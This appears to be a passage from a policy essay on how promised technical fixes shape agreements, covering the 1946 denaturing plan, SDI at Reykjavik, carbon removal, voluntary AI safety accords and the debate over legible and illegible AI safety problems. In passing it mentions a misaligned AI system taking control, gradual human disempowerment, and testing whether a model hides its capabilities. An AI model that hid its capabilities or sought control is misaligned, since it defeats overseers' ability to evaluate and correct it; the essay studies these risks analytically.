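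They were frank about the weaknesses of denaturing. A large plant could remove the denaturant, and later discoveries might make denatured material usable in weapons. A government that seized the fuel from one power station might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs. The press was less careful. Time magazine called the passage on denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report and said the plan's effectiveness depended on denaturing.

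General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, then called together twelve of the project's scientists to discuss how much safety denaturing could offer. The State Department (1946) released their statement on 9 April, twelve days after it had published the report. They wrote that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety, and that the report had never claimed it could. Building a separation plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, but a country that already had a plant would need only months. With some materials, denaturing would make a bomb far less effective but still possible. The scientists still expected denaturing to help within the proposed controls. Oppenheimer and another of the consultants, Charles Thomas, signed both documents, so the statement was more a clarification than a rebuttal.

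The scientists also warned against counting on even a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no separation plants existed, which the proposed authority was meant to provide. The authority would also run the dangerous plants that the safe power stations would depend on for fuel. Denaturing, like Fix B, was therefore worth little without the agreement and much more with it.

The plan loosened the controls in one respect by letting governments hold fissile material that experts judged harmless. Outsiders could not check that judgement because the technical facts were secret. In exchange, the plan offered governments a large civilian industry, and Barnard and colleagues believed that only safeguards built around such prospects could succeed. They also wanted the line between safe and dangerous activities to be constantly reconsidered. If denaturing had turned out to be easy to undo, the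 authority could have taken over the power stations as well.

According to Milestone Documents' *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the plan became the Truman administration's official policy in 1946. Bernard Baruch took a revised version to the United Nations that June, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Denaturing probably had little to do with the rejection. Acheson's committee had left open when the United States would stop making bombs, so Moscow would have had to accept controls while its rival kept a monopoly. Americans also had a reason to hesitate that, like the Soviet objection, did not depend on denaturing. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as it became known, the consultants acknowledged that the plan in full operation would end nearly every advantage the United States had in atomic energy.

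### A missile defence that nobody had built

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme to find ways of destroying Soviet ballistic missiles in flight, partly with weapons in space. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted such defences. Soviet leaders feared that the United States could strike first and then use these defences to stop the Soviet Union's remaining missiles.

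At Reykjavik on 12 October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev came close to an agreement on deep nuclear cuts. According to the American notes of their last session, the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), both sides' drafts would have halved strategic arms by the end of 1991 and barred withdrawal from the ABM Treaty for ten years. The Soviet draft would have eliminated the remaining strategic arms by the end of 1996, while the American draft would have eliminated all offensive ballistic missiles by then. Reagan added that he would be happy to get rid of all nuclear weapons.

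Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI research to laboratories for the ten years, while Reagan wanted all the testing that the ABM Treaty permitted, which on his reading included tests outdoors. The Los Angeles Times article *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* traced this disagreement to a long-running debate about what the treaty meant.

If both sides had carried out the bargain in full, SDI would have had no Soviet missiles to stop. Reagan called it insurance in case a madman one day built nuclear weapons again, and he offered to share it with the Soviet Union. He conceded that the United States might never build it because it could be too expensive, but he had promised the American people not to give it up. Gorbachev answered that if he allowed testing outside the laboratory, people at home would call him a fool. His worry had some basis, because a partial missile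 defense is more dangerous to a country halfway through dismantling its arsenal than to one with its full force.

SDI thus made signing harder for Reagan, in large part for political reasons that did not depend on whether the system would work. Edward Rowny, one of his arms control advisers, recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that most of the advisers thought Reagan could accept Gorbachev's proposal. Rowny and several others told him he was right to refuse limits on SDI.

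Even so, the dispute over SDI could block the missile cuts only because Gorbachev had tied the two together. Reagan complained about this in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. Two days after the summit, Gorbachev told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that he would accept "only the package", according to minutes published by the National Security Archive. He may have had little choice at Reykjavik, since the Politburo had approved his negotiating points beforehand and a Hoover Press chapter concludes that he probably could not go beyond them.

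In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped his demand for a single package and offered a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December, and it put no limits on SDI. SDI, a fix that was still unfinished, did not prevent the agreement once the parties stopped linking the two. But the INF Treaty did not cover strategic weapons. The two countries signed a treaty on those only in 1991, and it cut far less than either draft at Reykjavik would have.

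Some people credit SDI with bringing the Soviet Union to the negotiating table. In their view, Soviet leaders saw that they could not afford a new arms race in space and made concessions to avoid one. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, always felt that SDI played some role in the end of the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*.

Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet adviser on the defence industry, to test the claim that SDI forced the Soviet Union to negotiate. He found no sign that Moscow considered trading its strategic forces for limits on SDI. After walking out of arms talks in 1983, it returned with much the same positions. SDI also gave Soviet weapons designers an argument for funding. In July 1985 the government approved two large programmes of missile defence and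 space weapons, though most of the projects in them already existed. Podvig concludes that SDI impeded disarmament. Kataev's papers are better evidence on the defence industry than on what Gorbachev privately feared, but they are still strong evidence against the claim.

Podvig also explains why the Soviet objection faded. Right after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat an American shield. Engineers proposed decoys, missiles with shorter engine burn times, and anti-satellite weapons. Most of these needed no technical breakthrough and cost relatively little. With these plans, Soviet leaders no longer expected much of SDI and were confident enough to cut missiles whether or not it went ahead.

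This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Defence Council received the finished plans in July 1987, five months after Gorbachev had untied the package. According to notes from the National Security Archive, Gorbachev told a Politburo meeting on 26 February that untying the package would impress public opinion abroad more than any other step. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev had made the most powerful case for it a day earlier and, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty 1987-2019* (2019), did not base it on Soviet security or SDI.

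The Reykjavik summit might have failed even without the dispute over limiting SDI to laboratories. The National Security Archive's *The Reykjavik File* describes the American military's opposition to the proposed cuts. By 30 October Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's formula on research, but the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret American arms sales to Iran, was about to overwhelm the White House. SDI is the best explanation for why the two leaders left Reykjavik without an agreement, but it explains less well why they never reached that agreement later.

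### Carbon removal in climate plans

In climate policy, promised fixes enter the plans through the models that governments use to choose targets. Modellers use integrated assessment models, which combine the economy and the climate, to look for the cheapest way to meet a given target. These models count future costs for less than the same costs today. Suppose cutting a ton of carbon dioxide now costs $50, and removing a ton from the air in fifty years will cost $200. At a discount rate of 5%, that $200 counts as about $17 today, so the cheapest plan has fewer cuts now and more removal later. The calculation is correct if the removal happens, but no one has to set the $17 aside, and the machines needed for removal might never exist.

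The result is mitigation deterrence, in which governments delay or weaken emission cuts because they expect a later technical remedy. McLaren and Markusson (2020), in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, argue that this has happened repeatedly. They trace five periods and show that in each one, governments and modellers framed the target differently and considered new technologies.

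| Summit | Form of the target | Technologies in view | Delivery, as McLaren and Markusson judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stable concentrations of greenhouse gases | Energy efficiency, forests, nuclear power | Patchy; Britain's nuclear revival produced one plant |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Percentage cuts in emissions | Efficiency, cleaner fuels, carbon capture at power stations | Some efficiency and fuel switching; capture barely left the research stage |
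| Copenhagen, 2009 | Parts per million in the air | Carbon capture at fossil and bioenergy plants | Negligible |
| Durban, 2011, and Doha, 2012 | A total carbon budget | Carbon removal, mostly bioenergy with capture | Mostly imaginary |
| Paris, 2015 | A limit on warming | Bioenergy with capture, other forms of removal | Unproven |

Carbon capture takes carbon dioxide from a power station's exhaust and buries it. Modellers used it widely because it made targets cheaper to reach, chiefly by letting coal power close more slowly. In practice, McLaren and Markusson write, the promise that new fossil fuel plants were ready for capture equipment helped companies keep building them. Bioenergy with carbon capture let plans include even slower cuts, because crops take carbon dioxide out of the air as they grow, so burning them and burying the carbon would reverse past emissions.

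According to McLaren and Markusson, each technology began as a way to make a target cheaper to meet. Other emissions cuts then fell behind schedule, until the target could no longer be met in the models without the technology. They stress that scientists and modellers may make such promises in good faith, and that the resulting delay may be visible only in hindsight.

Unlike SDI, carbon removal did not prevent an agreement. In 2015 governments adopted the Paris Agreement, which aims to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. The expectation of future carbon removal probably made the 1.5°C goal easier to accept, since the models relied on removal even more to reach 1.5°C than 2°C. If McLaren and Markusson are right, it weakened near-term action instead, and a government could endorse an ambitious goal while doing little about it for years.

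Supporters of carbon removal reply that the world now needs both removal and deep cuts. Once emissions have exceeded the budget for a target, stopping them keeps the excess from growing but does little to shrink it. Some emissions, such as those from farming and aviation, are also very hard to end. McLaren and Markusson expect part of this objection and answer that every new technique competes with existing ones for research money and makes the problem feel less urgent. Their answer concerns how governments behave and doesn't refute the need for removal, but removal can be a bad reason to delay cuts even if it is necessary.

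Planning for carbon removal is a problem when it reduces the emissions cuts in a plan. This happens in the models that McLaren and Markusson describe, where future removal replaces near-term cuts. A government could prevent this by setting separate targets for cuts and removal, so that it could not make up a shortfall in cuts by promising more removal.

It is uncertain how much the promises delayed emissions cuts. McLaren and Markusson interpret the history, mostly through British examples, and do not identify a minister who chose a weaker cut because of a model. Cuts are expensive and unpopular, so governments might have put them off anyway. McLaren and Markusson also blame a political preference for markets and economic growth, and they note that the financial crisis reduced investment in carbon capture. They say little about solar and wind power, which became cheap and spread widely, and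 a fair count of climate promises would include those successes. The conflicting survey results on carbon removal do not settle the matter, because they concern the public and not officials.

### When a promise helps

These promises differed most in what would happen if the fix failed. Under the 1946 plan, the international authority would have owned the uranium mines and enrichment plants whether or not denaturing worked, and it could have taken over more if denaturing failed. A climate plan that relies on carbon removal has no such fallback, because the carbon dioxide will already be in the air if the removal machines are never built.

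An agreement can therefore protect itself by imposing the limits first and relaxing them once the fix works. In the example with a 20% chance of success, a state that stays out expects to lose 9 points in all. If it joins for good, it expects to lose 8.6. If it joins with the right to leave once the fix works, it expects to lose 8.2, because it escapes the cost of the agreement in the one case where the fix has made it poor value. On these figures, joining with a right to leave beats staying out whenever there is any chance that the fix will fail. The promise then stops being a reason to refuse. (This assumes that the result comes before most of the costs do. If the costs come first, the advantage shrinks and can disappear.)

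Such a clause would not have been enough at Reykjavik. Reagan's draft already allowed each side to deploy defences after ten years, and Gorbachev was willing to discuss them then. They disagreed about testing during those ten years. An agreement has to allow enough research to develop the fix without letting one party use that research as cover for gaining a dangerous lead. An AI treaty would face a similar problem if a limit on training large models also stopped experiments that safety researchers said they needed.

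Somebody also has to decide when the fix works, and those who want the limits lifted have a reason to declare success early. In 1946, scientists who knew the classified facts told the public within two weeks that denaturing alone could do little. Doubts about carbon removal were harder for ministers to see, because carbon removal was an assumption inside a model and ministers saw mainly the resulting target.

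## Whether voluntary safeguards displace binding rules

A company that already tests its models for dangerous abilities has a better argument against a law than one that only expects a breakthrough. Legislators can see the safeguards, and a law would add less to them. When firms restrain themselves so that the government won't do it for them, political scientists call it preemption. (American lawyers use the same word when a federal law cancels state laws, but "override" is the clearer term for that.)

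Voluntary safeguards can reduce support for a law even if they only appear to work, and the people who cared least about the law will probably be the first to stop giving it time and money. The theory and experiments on whether voluntary action preempts regulation concern pollution. The evidence on AI is limited to a short record of events.

### Doing just enough

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) analyses when firms benefit from cutting pollution to preempt a law. The 1998 version of the paper describes a game with three stages. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public sees the cuts and decides whether to organise and lobby for a law, which the firms lobby against. The firms then make and sell their goods under whatever rules result. Organising takes the public a lot of effort, because people have to learn how the pollution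 affects them and agree on what to ask for. Firms can therefore preempt a law by cutting less than it would have required, as long as they cut enough that a campaign for the rest isn't worth the effort.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would give the public protection worth 10 and that campaigning for it would cost 4, for a net gain of 6. If the firms first adopt safeguards worth 7, and a campaign could then raise the total to 11, the public has no reason to campaign, because it would still have only 7 after spending 4. The firms provide 7 instead of 10, and the public is better off by 1 than if it had campaigned for the law from the start. Maxwell and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on how the two sides' lobbying interacts, preempting a law in this way leaves both the firms and the public better off than a political fight would.

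If a campaign cost 11, the public would never start one and the firms would not need to offer anything. If it cost 1, the firms would have to offer nearly as much as the law and might prefer to fight. Between those extremes, the harder the public is to organise, the less firms do. A campaign for an AI treaty has to succeed in several countries, so it probably costs more than a campaign for a national law, and weaker safeguards would be enough to prevent it.

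The evidence for the theory comes from American factories, whose releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992 although no regulation limited them. Releases per dollar of goods shipped were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. Maxwell and colleagues treat higher membership as a sign that firms faced a greater threat of regulation. They adjusted for the possibility that pollution affects membership, but firms in those states may also have had greener managers. A federal law also helped prompt the cuts. From 1987 it made factories report their releases, and Maxwell and colleagues think that the publicity made further rules more likely.

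Their favourable conclusion holds only if firms cannot withdraw the safeguards, as when a logging company sells an environmental group the right to decide how it cuts trees. They also count only the effects on firms and their customers. They acknowledge that lobbying produces weaker rules than would be best for society, and that preemption may weaken protection further. With AI, people in other countries would share the danger without taking part in the bargain.

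Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, added timing to the theory. In their model, self-regulation saves administrative costs but delays public regulation. When a regulator is active, firms regulate themselves to keep it from acting, and activists keep up boycotts to make it act sooner. A delay of a year or two matters more in AI than in most industries because the systems change quickly.

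### Voters, activists and officials

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran separate experiments with voters, activists and government officials to see how each group reacted when companies joined voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. In a 2019 article for Stanford Graduate School of Business, Malhotra explained that companies that join these programmes may be trying to signal that they are solving the problem themselves and that costly regulation is unnecessary.

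Unlike the climate studies, which tested the public, these experiments tested officials who write rules. A modest programme could reasonably change a close decision about a pollution law, as a modest fix did in the earlier treaty example, so the results don't show that anyone made a mistake.

*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* describes two studies with a different result. News that companies had adopted a practice, such as sustainable forestry or keeping hens out of cages, could increase public support for a law requiring it, though the effect depended on people's politics. One explanation is that adoption by companies suggests the practice is reasonable and affordable.

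The two sets of results may be compatible because the studies asked about different laws. Malhotra and colleagues measured support for rules much stricter than what the firms had done, while the other studies measured support for making the firms' own practice compulsory. Voluntary action may increase support for a law that copies it and reduce support for one that goes further. No experiment has directly compared the two kinds of law for AI, but this explanation fits much of what happened in 2025 and 2026.

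### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration adopted "super intelligence" as its official term for AI the same day. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the company leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

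The companies promised four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended hacking by the model
- an internal team that checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
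- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and oversees the whole process

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. It has no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI. In the model that Gan (2026) applies to the accord in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the accord does not slow the race.

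The accord is well suited to preemption in some ways, since the companies acted together and agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Maxwell and colleagues found that firms can preempt a law in more situations when they coordinate, because otherwise each is tempted to leave the expense to its rivals. In the experiments with voters, activists and officials, the effect was also strongest when a whole industry joined. Five of the signatories develop frontier models in the United States, so an American legislator could reasonably see the accord as covering much of the industry. No Chinese or European developer signed, so a treaty negotiator could not reasonably see it that way. On this evidence, the accord should weaken demand for an American law more than demand for a treaty.

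But the companies left open the possibility of a law. Their accord includes the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." These steps are the controls and audits, so a law that made every promise binding would still not limit the speed of development.

The accord also differs from the theory in that the government signed it too. In the model, firms restrain themselves to hold off a government that might regulate them, but the Trump administration had been resisting binding rules for months. In February 2026 its intergovernmental affairs office told a Utah state senator that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans. The bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).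 In June Trump signed an order letting the government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but only if developers agreed. Newsday (2026) reported that he had postponed an earlier signing ceremony for a similar policy because he feared it would weaken America's technological lead. The lack of a federal law in late 2026 is therefore poor evidence that the accord displaced one.

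Demand for rules did not visibly collapse in the two months after the accord was signed. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The poll is weak evidence, because someone may oppose a data centre for its use of land or electricity without worrying about AI. On 1 December, a Republican legislator, a technology lobbyist and a privacy advocate agreed at a panel in Washington that AI needs more oversight (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Demand might have been even higher without the accord.

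### How long voluntary promises last

The pollution model assumes that firms can't withdraw their safeguards, but an AI company can rewrite its own policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company's models need as they become more capable. It used to include a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped it. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version centers on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

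A pause hurts a company most when its rivals are close behind, and that is the case for which Anthropic dropped its pledge. This is one promise by one company, which made the change openly, but it shows a weakness in the argument that preemption leaves the public better off. Anyone who had stopped campaigning for a law because of the pledge would have had to organise again.

Other promises have expired. In 2024 leading AI companies signed the AI Elections Accord, promising to improve detection of AI-generated content and assess their models for risks to elections. The accord expired at the end of that year, and the Munich Security Conference, where it began, did not try to replace it in 2025, according to Kraus (2025) in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*.

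Laws don't always last either. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". But weakening the law took a legislative vote and the governor's signature, which gave opponents a chance to object, while Anthropic needed only its own decision to weaken its voluntary safeguards.

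### When company practice becomes law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. Several leading developers had already published frameworks, so the law made part of their existing practice compulsory. A developer may still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. A law of this kind can therefore punish a company for quietly breaking its promises, but it can't stop a company from formally withdrawing a pledge to pause.

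In the European Union the binding duties came first. The AI Act imposes obligations on companies that develop general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. Preemption nearly happened there as well. Kraus describes how France, Germany and Italy argued in late 2023 for voluntary self-regulation in place of the Act's rules on general-purpose models. They said European firms needed room to compete, and a former French minister who had co-founded the AI company Mistral warned that the Act could kill it. They were trying to avoid the cost of rules, not arguing that existing safeguards made rules unnecessary.

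American proposals have since moved from publishing safety plans to checking them. Illinois SB 315, for example, includes mandatory audits. Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026. Others in the industry called for international rules that same month. A company that already pays for safeguards has an interest in making its rivals pay for them too. It may also prefer one national law to many state laws.

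Members of Congress have tried to offer companies that exchange. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the failed Utah bill, signed the letter and later told the Washington panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

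In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on these developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

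In this case a weaker rule has not displaced stricter ones so far. A possible reason, based on the pollution model, is that state lawmakers are already organised and have their own powers to defend, so it would take large concessions to overcome their opposition. No comparable group of officials backs an international treaty.

Even a successful law may only make existing practice compulsory. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) warned that political talk about safety could leave activists with nothing to demand except auditing, evaluation and risk mitigation. Chen was worried about surveillance and workers' loss of power, not about a treaty, but the objection also applies to limits on development. Legislators can easily require auditing because companies already do some of it, but no company has a working practice of slowing down in step with its rivals that a law could copy.

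### From national law to a treaty

So far, company practices have spread across borders more easily than legal obligations have. Kraus cites Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser to President Biden, as saying that the G7's 2023 code of conduct was "built heavily upon" promises that leading companies had made to the White House. Like those promises, the code was voluntary. In 2024 the Biden administration signed a binding AI treaty under the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, but it sought exemptions for private companies.

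A national law could make a treaty more or less attractive. In the earlier example, a treaty cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 4%, at a cost equal to 5 percentage points of risk. Suppose developers at home and abroad each account for half of the original risk, and the treaty cuts each half from 5% to 2%. If the state first passes a national law that makes its own developers equally safe, the total risk falls to 7%. The treaty would then remove only 3 more points, and the state would refuse to join if the cost were still 5.

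The burden of joining would probably fall as well, because domestic companies would already be doing much of what the treaty requires. If the national law accounted for 3 of the 5 points, the treaty would add only 2 and the state should join, but if the law accounted for only 1, the treaty would add 4 and the state should stay out. The effect of a national law therefore depends largely on why the state disliked the treaty. A law that requires audits removes the objection that audits are expensive, but it does little for a government that objects to foreign inspectors or to losing a military lead.

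The current American objection is mostly of the second sort. At a summit in India in February 2026, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke of rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). An American audit law would not address that objection, and it would give officials a domestic system to point to when other governments proposed a shared one. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act already applies in 27 countries, and companies that must comply with it would gain if their American and Chinese competitors had to meet similar rules.

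## The dispute within AI safety over solving problems that hold back deployment

The safeguards that companies cite when legislators propose a law usually began as research. Some people who want AI development held back suspect that part of this research undermines that goal. The dispute concerns AI directly, but the evidence is thin. People argue in essays, forum posts and comments, relying on incidents and guesses about how executives will behave, and nobody has run an experiment.

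### Problems that leaders can see

In November 2025 Wei Dai, who has written about AI alignment for many years, tried to work out why it upset him that a certain philosopher was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. He had often said that he wanted more philosophers in the field. He gave his answer in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). A problem is legible, or visible, if company leaders and policymakers can easily see or understand it. It is illegible, or hidden, if it is obscure, hard to follow or in a blind spot that many people share. His argument has four steps:

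1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or to let others deploy it, while a problem they can see looks unsolved.
2. They are much more likely to go ahead despite a problem they cannot see.
3. Solving a visible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the hidden ones.
4. So work on visible problems does little to prevent a catastrophe and may even make one more likely, while making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

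One of Dai's visible problems is chatbots that help terrorists build biological weapons. He gave no examples of hidden problems in the original post because he expected readers to dismiss them as unreal, though he later published a list. One example that came up in the comments was gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI systems take over their roles in the economy and politics. Some researchers find this danger obvious, while others think solving alignment would remove it.

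The difficulty with examples also weakens the argument. Leaders may overlook a problem because they have a blind spot or because the problem is not real. One commenter suspected that researchers had neglected many such problems for good reason.

Dai also applied the argument to people who campaign for a halt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which moved from alignment research to campaigning, concentrates on the danger that a misaligned AI system will take control. Dai argued that if someone made a breakthrough in alignment, the public and policymakers would see no further reason to hold AI back, even though the hidden problems would remain. For the same reason, a treaty that governments want only because of one danger could lose support once somebody appears to have removed that danger. Dai would stop AI development first and then search patiently for problems people have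 missed.

### What decides the date of deployment

A home-made model shows how much depends on whether leaders really wait. Suppose a system is good enough to sell in year R, and the visible problem appears solved in year V. If leaders wait for both, deployment comes in year

D = max(V, R)

Suppose the system is good enough to sell in year 2 and researchers solve the hidden problem in year 6. These and the other figures are invented.

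| Case | Visible problem solved | Deployment | Years exposed to the visible problem | Years exposed to the hidden problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders wait | Year 5 | Year 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaders wait, and work on the visible problem speeds up | Year 3 | Year 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Leaders wait, and somebody shows them the hidden problem | Year 5 | Year 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaders don't wait | Year 5 | Year 2 | 3 | 4 |
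| Leaders don't wait, and work on the visible problem speeds up | Year 3 | Year 2 | 1 | 4 |

Faster work on the visible problem triples the exposure to the hidden one if leaders wait for a solution before deploying, as Dai fears. If they would deploy anyway, the same work removes two years of danger with no downside.

Several commenters thought that leaders would not delay deployment. One called Dai's first step "the halt assumption" and pointed to Grok, xAI's chatbot. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after Grok called itself MechaHitler. Another expected competition to push firms to deploy a system even if everyone could see a 20% chance of catastrophe.

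Dai replied that his argument still holds if "visible problems" is replaced with "problems that are likely to delay deployment in practice". This keeps the argument valid but narrows its conclusion, because applying it now requires knowing which problems those are. A commenter gave the example of a model specification, the document that describes how a company wants its models to behave. Anthropic would hardly postpone a model because its specification was mediocre, so improving the document makes the model safer without bringing its release forward. Someone else defended the original argument by saying that current systems aren't very dangerous, so leaders' behaviour today is a poor guide to what they will do later.

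Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, had already responded to a similar worry about that method. Dai paraphrased him as saying that solving a less visible problem sometimes depends on solving a more visible one. Researchers may have to learn to align today's models before they can align much more capable ones. Dai questioned how strong this dependence is and asked whether even less visible problems would be safer to work on.

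In the model, Christiano's reply succeeds only if something besides the visible problem holds deployment back. Suppose work on the hidden problem can start only when the visible one is solved, and then takes three years. If leaders deploy as soon as the visible problem is solved, solving it sooner brings deployment and the hidden solution forward equally, and the exposure stays at three years. But if something else holds deployment back until year 5, solving the visible problem in year 3 instead of year 5 cuts the exposure from three years to one. A binding rule could impose that delay, provided that it did not lapse as soon as the visible problem looked solved. Dai's reason for avoiding visible problems would then mostly disappear.

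One commenter on Dai's post distrusted reasoning in which people avoid doing something good because others might respond badly. Dai answered that many people in the field already reason this way about research that makes AI more capable. The commenter thought the cases differed because that research builds the dangerous thing directly. The geoengineering game described earlier partly supports this distrust, since its policymakers held back a useful technology in the mistaken belief that citizens would stop contributing. Acting on Dai's argument could also do harm if it is wrong. One reader said the post had made them care slightly less about protecting against AI-related chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

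### Careful laboratories and careless ones

A different argument against safety research without regulation appeared in 2026. It starts from the fact that some laboratories are more careful than others, and it doesn't depend on leaders waiting for anything.

| Step | Reply |
|---|---|
| A laboratory with more capable AI improves its systems faster, because it attracts more investment and can use its own models for research. | The leading laboratories' systems are still about equally capable, as the argument's author accepts. |
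| Careful laboratories develop AI more slowly, because they follow higher safety standards. | Some safety work improves the product and pays for itself. |
| Reckless laboratories are more likely to cause a catastrophe. | Few people dispute this. |
| Without regulation, careful laboratories adopt more of the new safeguards than reckless ones do. | This is true of costly safeguards, but profitable ones spread to everybody. |
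| Strong safety research with weak regulation therefore makes it more likely that a reckless laboratory leads the field. | This follows only where safeguards cost a laboratory more than they earn. |

The author thinks the claim that safeguards slow a laboratory down is perhaps the weakest step in the argument. The claim has some support, since tests use computing power and a failed test can force a developer to retrain a model. Investors may prefer a company that spends its money on making models more capable instead of on safeguards. A careful company may also turn down profitable work. The author's example is Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, after which the government designated the company a supply chain risk and so kept federal contractors from using its products.

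Whether safeguards really slow a laboratory depends on what they bring in. Suppose they take a share s of its resources in each generation of models and raise its income by a share r. It keeps pace with a careless rival if

(1 − s)(1 + r) ≥ 1

If safeguards take 10% of a careful laboratory's resources, they must raise its income by about 11% for it to keep up with its rival. After five generations, the careful laboratory has about three quarters of its rival's resources if safeguards raise its income by 5%, and nearly a fifth more than its rival if they raise it by 15%. These figures are also invented, and they assume that a laboratory reinvests everything it earns.

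The evidence about real safeguards is mixed. Guest and colleagues point out that human feedback has made models better at summarising text and more likely to refuse harmful requests. They think it made GPT-4 more useful and so brought OpenAI more money for its next models. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, describes doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents as a leading obstacle to their adoption. A developer that removed those doubts would probably win customers. But few customers pay extra for an outside audit, or for a release delayed three months to check whether the model hides its capabilities.

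The argument therefore holds for safeguards like Fix B in the earlier example, which developers adopt only where someone requires them. In that example, Fix B lowered the risk from 10% to 9% without an agreement. But if careful laboratories adopt it and fall behind, the risk could rise instead, say to 11%. An agreement that brings the risk down to 1% would then cut it by 10 percentage points, compared with 6 before anyone invented the safeguard. On these assumptions, safety research increases the risk until governments act, and gives them a stronger reason to act.

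The author advises spending more on lobbying and policy, preferably without cutting research budgets. A national law would deal with reckless laboratories at home, but keeping careful countries from falling behind careless ones would take an international agreement.

### A task without an end date

In 2025 the AI researcher Stephen Casper argued that his field was wrong to treat safety as a task that could be finished. He wrote that alignment is enough only if the combined effects of many systems cause no catastrophe and the people who control AI are reliably benevolent and responsible. He expects powerful AI to spread, as earlier transformative technologies did, and he expects some of its owners to be malicious or reckless. He also thinks people who follow the best safety practices of their day seldom cause disasters.

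He compared AI with nuclear technology. Engineers have nearly solved the nuclear version of alignment, since reactors reliably produce electricity and warheads reliably destroy cities, but the danger of nuclear war remains for institutional reasons. He concluded that the field should prioritize building government capacity, making developers more transparent and accountable, and preparing for disasters. He also noted that the emphasis on alignment suits AI companies well, because they would become enormously rich and powerful if they succeeded at it.

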